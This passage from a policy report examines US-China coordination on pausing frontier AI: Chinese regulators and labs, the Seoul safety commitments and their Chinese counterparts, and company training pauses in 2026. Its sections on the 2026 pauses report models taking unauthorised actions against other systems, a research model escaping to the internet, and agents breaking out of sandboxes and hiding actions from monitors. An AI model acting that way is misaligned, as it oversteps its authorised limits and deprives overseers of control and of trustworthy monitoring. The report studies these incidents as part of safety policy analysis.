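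So many agencies share responsibility for AI that a pause would probably need a lot of coordination. The humanlike-AI rules came from the internet regulator, the economic planning agency, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, according to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten departments issued separate rules on ethical review of AI in the same month. Joint rules may reflect careful preparation rather than disagreement among agencies. But a limit on training would give regulators more power while making it harder for planning and industry officials to meet their growth targets.

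In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that China was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after officials had met technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access. At the Shanghai conference, however, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop publishing their models' weights. He suggests that the laboratories might not yet have heard, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the planned restriction might be narrower than the reports implied. MacCarthy, writing the same month, thought China was already moving towards closed models. If specialists can't tell whether Beijing has settled on a policy for releases, foreign governments should be careful about treating one company's release as a state decision.

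Local governments have their own interests. They offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials. Graylin reports that regional leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A long pause could hurt a city's results on the first three. Harvard Kennedy School's Rajawali Institute describes how central guidance on AI passes through local governments and state investors before it reaches factories. A mayor whose city had invested in an AI company would have a reason to interpret an order to slow down in the company's favor.

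State investors add to this pressure because they now have money at stake in DeepSeek's success. Their share of its second round comes to about 28 billion yuan, and they include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Graylin found that central and local governments were both asking start-ups for shares, but that founders who wanted to sell abroad often resisted because state ownership could put off foreign customers.

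No single Chinese safety body could settle these disputes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes, dates from February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Triolo describes it as a network of organisations. He thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the best technical skills for testing frontier models, but there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so other developers might not want to hand theirs over.

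Experts outside government can influence policy too. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* notes that Western essays on powerful AI circulate freely in China and that technology outlets discuss them. It infers that the state has no settled position on the subject. Censors may not consider these essays important. But the article also cites research by Matt Sheehan, who found that Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers study foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulation.

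Xi can overrule any of these groups on a question he has decided. Where he hasn't decided, or has given only a general instruction, they can delay a measure or carry it out loosely. China's version of ratification therefore happens mostly during implementation. A Chinese negotiator could sincerely promise a limit on training and later find that a ministry had exempted favoured projects or that a city had ignored violations.

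### Four companies compared

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot would face different pressures in a pause. The table's entries on safety policy rely on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, which gave DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba grades of D or D-minus and did not grade Moonshot. The best American companies got a C-plus.

| Company | Ownership | Known state ties | Published safety policy |
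|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang controls about 84 percent | Votes for the national AI fund, large state investors, travel limits on staff | No frontier safety framework in the 2025 index, but published safety tests of its R1 model |
| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | State-backed 1 percent of a media subsidiary, travel limits on staff | No frontier safety framework in the 2025 index |
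| Zhipu | Began at Tsinghua University; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Investment from several city governments | No frontier safety framework in the 2025 index, despite an earlier international pledge |
| Moonshot | Private, with venture investors and Alibaba among its backers | Fewer known than the others | No widely known framework |

Alibaba can probably best afford a pause, because it also earns money from shopping and cloud computing. Its statements are also somewhat easier to trust, since American investors could sue if it misled them about something important. Zhipu has extensive ties to local governments, which might help it get an exemption. Moonshot depends more on investors who expect rapid growth and who recently valued it at about $50 billion. DeepSeek's founder has the most freedom to stop, but DeepSeek publishes so little about itself that outsiders might not notice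 if he stopped.

A company with few state ties is still subject to the state. InternetUA also relayed a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude. A framework alone would not show that a company was ready to pause. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, not as a research priority of their own. Such companies may obey an order quickly but may be less likely to notice a danger that the rules don't mention.

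### How China answered the calls for pacing

Beijing first responded officially to Amodei's essay on 14 September 2026, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026) also reports that the commerce ministry responded to American accusations of distillation by saying that many companies used the technique and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

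State newspapers attacked those proposing a slowdown. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for it were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. China Daily compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily also wrote that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

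The same day, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the internet regulator. It warned that AI was starting to show a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and that people might fail to anticipate or control the speed of its development. Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down. The body could hardly have written the framework in the two days since his essay, so at least some Chinese officials had probably developed this concern independently. Beijing rejected a plan that would preserve the American lead, but it didn't deny the danger, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks.

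Chinese developers gave other reasons for their reluctance. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He objected to a few companies controlling the technology, so a treaty between governments might not satisfy him. The article treats Chinese companies' release of 16 models in a month as a sign that they have little interest in pacing. The releases are weak evidence of this, because the companies must have begun much of the work before Amodei published his essay, and the number of releases doesn't show how fast their research is moving.

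Even before the September debate, developers at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because companies with too little computing power are more likely to skip safety tests. If Washington cared about safety, they said, it would let them have more. They also want the chips for other reasons. They could make their argument more convincing by publishing how much computing power they already use for safety tests and which tests they have had to skip for lack of it.

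Chinese researchers also opposed slowing down, but were more open to working with the United States. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a December report in the South China Morning Post in which experts including Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan generally held that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation. At the July conference, several people told Graylin without prompting that they would support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

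## Safety commitments signed by companies from rival states

In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The British and South Korean governments had secured these Frontier AI Safety Commitments for an AI summit in Seoul, and the UK government called them a world first because the signatories included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. The US and Chinese governments did not have to agree to anything, so the commitments are a useful test of whether companies from rival states can cooperate when their governments do not.

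### What the companies promised at Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and check whether its models had crossed them;
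- explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if it couldn't;
- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal overly sensitive commercial information.

The companies were to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The strictest promise, in the fourth paragraph, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. On paper this goes further than the White House Accord, which only American companies signed and which has no equivalent promise.

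The commitments give companies several ways to avoid keeping this promise. Each company chooses its own thresholds, after consulting its home government "as appropriate". It may also revise its approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including the fourth, as long as it publishes its reasons. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer a few months behind the leaders, as most Chinese developers are, could argue that the commitments don't apply to its models.

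Companies can share details that are too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Zhipu could therefore report to Beijing and OpenAI to Washington, and neither company would have a right to see the other's evidence.

### Who published a safety framework

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the Seoul summit. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined a few days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

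| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 9 of 11 (not IBM or Inflection AI) |
| China | Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | None | 1 of 2 (Naver) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None | 1 of 2 (G42) |
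| Canada | Cohere | None | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | None | 0 of 1 |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR does not count either as a full framework for severe risks. Zhipu seems not to have published one since.

If the eight failures to publish a framework had fallen at random among the 20 companies, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among them would be only about 5 percent. This suggests a real difference, but nationality may not be the cause. The three Chinese signatories are young companies, and so are Mistral and Inflection AI, which also didn't publish a framework even though they faced no American sanctions.

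At most nine of the 12 frameworks resulted from the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit.

Independent reviewers have criticized what the companies published. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, set up a public tracker to grade the signatories. Its announcement, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that company frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

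This resembles what happened to the earlier promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average score was only a little over half of the available points. A company might do more than it discloses, but a competitor in another country can't rely on work it can't see.

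### Has any company kept the promise to stop?

No signatory seems to have publicly abandoned a model because it could not keep the risks below a threshold. Several companies paused work or held back releases in 2026, but none seems to have cited the Seoul commitments as the reason. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. This was a way to reduce the risk of deployment, which the commitments also require, but Anthropic did not give up the model.

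Perhaps no model has yet posed a risk that its developer considered intolerable, so the lack of a case doesn't prove that anyone broke the promise. But a company that chooses its own thresholds can also move them as its models get close.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for a company in a close race, though Anthropic can still point to the clause that lets signatories revise their approach.

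That exception is understandable, because holding back alone is a company's worst outcome in the repeated game. Anthropic had promised to hold back even if its competitors did not, and withdrew the promise when the race was close.

### The Chinese companies' own commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists them by their legal names. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud company and all three Chinese companies that have joined the Seoul commitments. Moonshot was not among them.

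Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concludes from identical wording that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had also approached other Chinese companies, so Zhipu being the only Chinese signatory in 2024 does not show that the others had no interest. Singer thinks Beijing often prepares to join international efforts by first launching a domestic version, because Chinese officials accept an idea more readily if it has Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

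A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, led work on a revised version in July 2025. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) prints it in Chinese and English.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | Chinese framework, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | "Severe risks", which each company specifies | Data poisoning, privacy, weak infrastructure, bias, uncontrollable agents | Data poisoning, privacy, weak infrastructure, misuse in high-risk settings |
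| Trigger for action | Published thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no explicit duty to publish them | Same as in 2024 |
| Promise to stop | Yes, for both development and deployment | None | None |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Red-teaming before each release or update | Same as in 2024 |
| Open models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures | Same as in 2024 |
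| International cooperation | Contribute to international standards and best practice | No specific promise | Exchange experience of assessing and preventing risks |

The most important difference is that neither Chinese version includes a promise to stop. A Chinese company could discover an intolerable risk, follow its procedures for dealing with it, and continue training without breaking either version, whereas the Seoul commitments would require an American company to stop if it could not reduce the same risk. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over.

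The Chinese commitments are stronger than the Seoul commitments on open models, which many Chinese companies release. The Seoul commitments apply the same terms to all releases. A developer can't recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, so any precautions have to come before release.

The 2025 revision added a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk settings, which brought the Chinese commitments closer to Western concerns about weapons and cyberattacks. But it dropped the 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. Loss of control is the danger that Amodei and many Chinese scientists emphasise, and a joint pause would have to address it.

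It is also unclear whether the companies have signed the revision. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the second round of commitments lacks some important companies, notably DeepSeek. A reader replied beneath the article that this was misleading, because the second round was only a work plan for the future, and DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the original commitments. If the reader is right, the Chinese companies were reporting progress to the organisation that ran the scheme, which the Seoul signatories had no common procedure for doing. The state research institute also promised to use disclosure and testing to help put the framework into practice, but outsiders would need to see the test results to know whether a company had become more careful.

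### What companies signed at later summits

The summits after Seoul produced no stronger promise that bound both American and Chinese developers. Singer had hoped many more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments at Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI joined, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent stayed out. The governments were further apart than the companies. China signed the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

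The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), companies voluntarily promised to share findings about how people use AI in the economy and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful, but neither includes a danger threshold or a commitment to stop. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names American, Canadian and Indian signatories, but no Chinese ones. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was no longer a core theme of the summit.

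China then founded an organisation of states, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). It could one day set standards for companies, but no company took on a new safety duty when its government signed.

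Two days after the signing, the China AI Safety and Development Association held a closed-door discussion in Shanghai about evaluation and standards for frontier AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The discussion took place despite what DigiChina's *Forum* calls tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at the two countries' frontier models. Technical contact between experts thus continued, even though the companies were no longer signing new promises together.

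### How state rivalry reached Zhipu

Zhipu, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the Seoul commitments, which did not require them to do business with each other. The rivalry between China and the United States affected Zhipu almost at once. A month after the Seoul summit, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models, and Zhipu offered to help them switch to Zhipu's. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

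Washington acted more directly against Zhipu in January 2025, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List and accused it of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed the accusation. American companies need a licence to send controlled technology to a listed organisation. The list does not forbid conversations about safety, but its limits on technical subjects are unclear, so an American safety team might reasonably ask a lawyer before explaining its testing methods to Zhipu. When Washington listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, Elmgren and colleagues expected the listing to discourage exchanges with its researchers.

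Zhipu stayed in the Seoul commitments after Washington listed it, and two more Chinese companies joined them three weeks after the listing. Zhipu missed the deadline for its framework soon after it was listed, but other companies also missed the deadline. The restrictions may have made Zhipu less willing to cooperate, although there is no public evidence of that.

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond, and Turner, writing for the technology outlet DIGIT, pointed out that the findings did not prove unauthorised distillation. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Zhipu timed the model's open release to the minute when access to Anthropic's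 Claude Fable 5 ended, and describes this as turning an American ban into a selling point.

Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, was more cautious two months later. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu used the time to strengthen its controls and test the model with vetted security partners. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, who said that as far as he knew no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before.

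Zhipu lost little by delaying, because customers could already pay to use the model. It published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the accusation matters here because both companies had promised at Seoul to keep severe risks below a threshold.

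Nobody outside Zhipu can say whether it broke that promise, because it never published a threshold. Zhipu might also deny that GLM-5.3 counted as frontier AI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in August the model scored 60 on an index of general ability, three points behind the best American model. Yet in Zhipu's own tests, it was slightly better than every other model at finding vulnerabilities. A definition of frontier AI based on general ability could therefore exclude a model that is at the frontier in the skill that makes it dangerous.

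The episode suggests that American pressure neither stopped Zhipu from taking a safety measure nor made it adopt the Seoul rules. Zhipu attributed the delay to what the model could do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, first warned publicly about GLM-5.3 three days after Zhipu announced it, so his warning can't have caused the delay. Zhipu may still have wanted to reassure foreign customers or governments, and one delay is too little evidence to distinguish that motive from concern about safety.

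### What a pledge can change

A public pledge can make restraint slightly easier if breaking it damages a company's reputation. Suppose that with a foreign rival present, a company would lose 1 in customers and staff if others saw it break its pledge. Its payoff from racing alone would then fall from 5 to 4, and the threshold for cooperation would fall from 0.75 to

(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67.

A pledge's effect depends on others noticing a breach and caring about it. Zhipu's missed deadline was easy to notice, but it doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong almost a year later, its market value was $7 billion, according to CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. If others can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, the pledge leaves the payoffs unchanged.

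The Seoul commitments also aren't reciprocal, since each company's promise depends only on its own models. If OpenAI found an intolerable risk it couldn't reduce, it would have to stop, but Zhipu could continue until it found a similar risk in its own models. A reciprocal pledge would require OpenAI to warn the other signatories, who would then hold back comparable models until they had checked them. This would protect the first company to find a problem from losing customers to the others. But the companies would have to trust each other's tests, and American competition law might prevent such an agreement.

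Still, the shared vocabulary is useful. Companies in both countries have now promised in writing to test models before release, manage risk throughout development and name people responsible for safety. If the US and Chinese governments negotiated testing standards, their officials could start from these promises and try to turn the Chinese "baselines" into thresholds. The companies would already have staff who understood the terms.

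### From pledges to laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments mostly see them as a first stage. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said formal regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Singer calls such commitments "temporary scaffolding" that companies can use until governments create something permanent.

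He has some evidence for this from China. In 2019 and 2020, the same industry alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline, which later provided a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A ministry guides the alliance, so it may have been writing down what officials already intended to require. That would weaken the claim that the pledge caused the rules, but the pledge could still have been an early sign of them.

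California has also turned the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty, through SB 53. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is better evidence for the effect of law than of pledges, although legislators could build on frameworks that companies had already written.

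California can't easily enforce that duty on Zhipu, but if Beijing turned the same promise into law, companies in both countries would face similar limits without a treaty. The two sets of promises are already similar enough for this to work for testing and for naming a person responsible for safety. It would not work for stopping a dangerous model, because Chinese companies' domestic commitments include no such promise for Beijing to turn into law.

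## What happened to company pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that it no longer has to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop commitments that other developers did not match, but many people had read the old policy as a firm promise to pause even if no one else did.

The competitor does not have to be Chinese, so a close American rival excuses Anthropic from pausing. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means more than that, the policy will almost never require Anthropic to pause. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work several times later in the year without being required to by law or by an agreement with a rival.

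### The pauses after July's break-ins

Anthropic was already withholding a model when it changed its policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Claude Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Gizmodo reported that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April.

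The first pauses in training followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

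OpenAI gave two reasons, the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing work on a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

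The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the large runs were for future versions of Astra, so any time lost to the hold would delay later models. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. It also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August most of this training had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk environments were still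 paused pending manual review or a better classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour.

### OpenAI's September pause and its end

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded with a wider pause that covered training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models. Just over a week later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

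OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some of them used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before ending the pause.

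But OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, 22 days after training restarted. A competitor that had stopped its own training in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have waited an extra 22 days, twice the length of OpenAI's pause. In the repeated game, such delays make cooperation harder to sustain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

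### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic began its last pause of the year without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also postponed the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

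Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

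The table compares the four episodes. It lists the most prominent releases, not every model that came out.

| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November–January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release; the largest planned run | Outside cyber tests; higher-risk training environments | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
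| **What continued** | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Other reinforcement learning | Break-out tests by AI agents | Smaller research projects |
| **Stated reason** | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible cyber abilities | Its models' unauthorised actions | A model's escape to the internet; GPT-6.1's behaviour in tests | Higher standards for security and alignment |
| **Length** | Two weeks; longer for the largest run, which restarted on 28 August | Several weeks; longer for some environments | 11 days; no new date known for GPT-6.1 | At least six weeks |
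| **American rivals' releases** | Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, by early September | GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, by early September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| **Chinese developers' releases** | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | None known to match the best American models | Zhipu missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 |
| **Did the company cite China?** | No | Not as a reason | Not as a reason | Yes, to show that the delay was costly |

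### Separate decisions

The two summer pauses overlapped because the companies had similar accidents at about the same time. In August, Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies had no formal agreement. He compared the moment to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but conceded that no rule forced the AI companies to do either.

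The employees' open letter may have influenced the summer pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of it. One of them, Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, nevertheless hoped that companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". The letter could have made it easier for executives to admit to a pause, but both companies had urgent security problems and would probably have stopped some work without it.

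No company is known to have paused in response to a rival's pause. When OpenAI paused in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the escape. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI responded within hours with principles for limiting superintelligence but did not pause. OpenAI did match Anthropic's earlier promise to admit embedded evaluators, which suggests that companies copy each other's less demanding commitments more readily.

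None of the pauses depended on what a competitor did, either. OpenAI did not offer to wait longer if Anthropic also stopped, and Anthropic did not threaten to resume if Google continued. The events of 2026 therefore do not test the threat that sustains cooperation in the repeated game.

Governments did not publicly try to end any of these pauses. President Trump attacked the general idea of a slowdown, but Kratsios and Sacks had both said that a company could hold back a model it thought unsafe. The US government had also restricted some models itself. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The paper describes this nominally voluntary system as secret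 licensing in practice and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models. So Washington did put American developers at a disadvantage for safety reasons in 2026, though it restricted their releases and not their training.

### Did Google and Meta matter more than China?

American competitors were the more immediate threat to a company that paused. OpenAI had spent part of the summer repairing its safeguards. When Astra came out, the analysis company Artificial Analysis ranked it below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 on its general index, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Astra did much better on cybersecurity tests, and nobody knows how it would have ranked without the pause.

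Google kept releasing models during Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Anthropic's customers had a strong alternative, but not that Google sped up to take advantage of the delay, because it must have done most of the work before the delay began. Siegler thought in August that Google had fallen behind again, and a company that is behind has more to gain by carrying on while the leaders wait.

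Amodei's figures also suggest that American competition was more pressing than Chinese competition. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, a complete six-week stop would use up almost half of that lead, but only 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, so it should lose less than this in both cases.

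The Chinese developers had some relevance. Companies can lose customers to a model that is cheaper and nearly as good, as GLM-5.3 was in August. Mythos had also been held back while the American lead was, on most estimates, well under a year. But neither company is known to have given competition with China as its reason for ending a pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to raising foreign competition in August. Explaining why the safety work was urgent, he spoke of preparing for similar development "outside of OpenAI and in the broader world", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

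This counts against the view that rivalry with China rules out restraint, at least restraint that lasts only a few weeks. It fits better with the companies' argument for domestic rules, because a law that bound Google and Meta would have removed much of the competitive disadvantage of these pauses without Beijing's cooperation. A year-long pause would be different, and Amodei still cites authoritarian states as a reason not to stop altogether.

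The pauses cannot show whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. OpenAI's 11-day pause could have shortened its lead over a Chinese developer working at normal speed by at most 11 days, while estimates of how far Chinese developers trail differ by months. The pauses also cannot show whether Chinese developers slow down when they have fewer American models to copy, because American companies kept releasing models throughout. There were only four episodes, at two companies, and no company stopped all its frontier work. No group of companies has yet tried a long joint pause.

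### Forced pauses and chosen ones

Most of the year's pauses followed something going wrong, and the repeated game helps explain why companies stopped without an agreement. With a foreign rival present, a company earns 1 if everyone races and −1 if it alone holds back, so it normally races. But if an incident shows that another break-in is likely, racing on without repairs would reduce the company's payoff by x through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. Racing would then earn it 1 − x, which is worse than the −1 from stopping alone if x is more than 2. Once repairs have brought x below 2, the company does better by starting again.

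OpenAI's September pause fits this description closely. It began with an escape and ended once OpenAI had repaired the flaws it found, without any change in what competitors were doing. Such a pause is evidence that a company will stop to fix a fault that threatens it. It is much weaker evidence that the company would stop over a danger that falls mostly on other people, or one it does not yet know how to fix.

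OpenAI's hold on its largest run is harder to classify. It came after the Hugging Face attack, but the company was also reacting to what Astra might be able to do and wanted more evidence of alignment before training later versions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of internal tests, without waiting for the model to cause harm outside the company.

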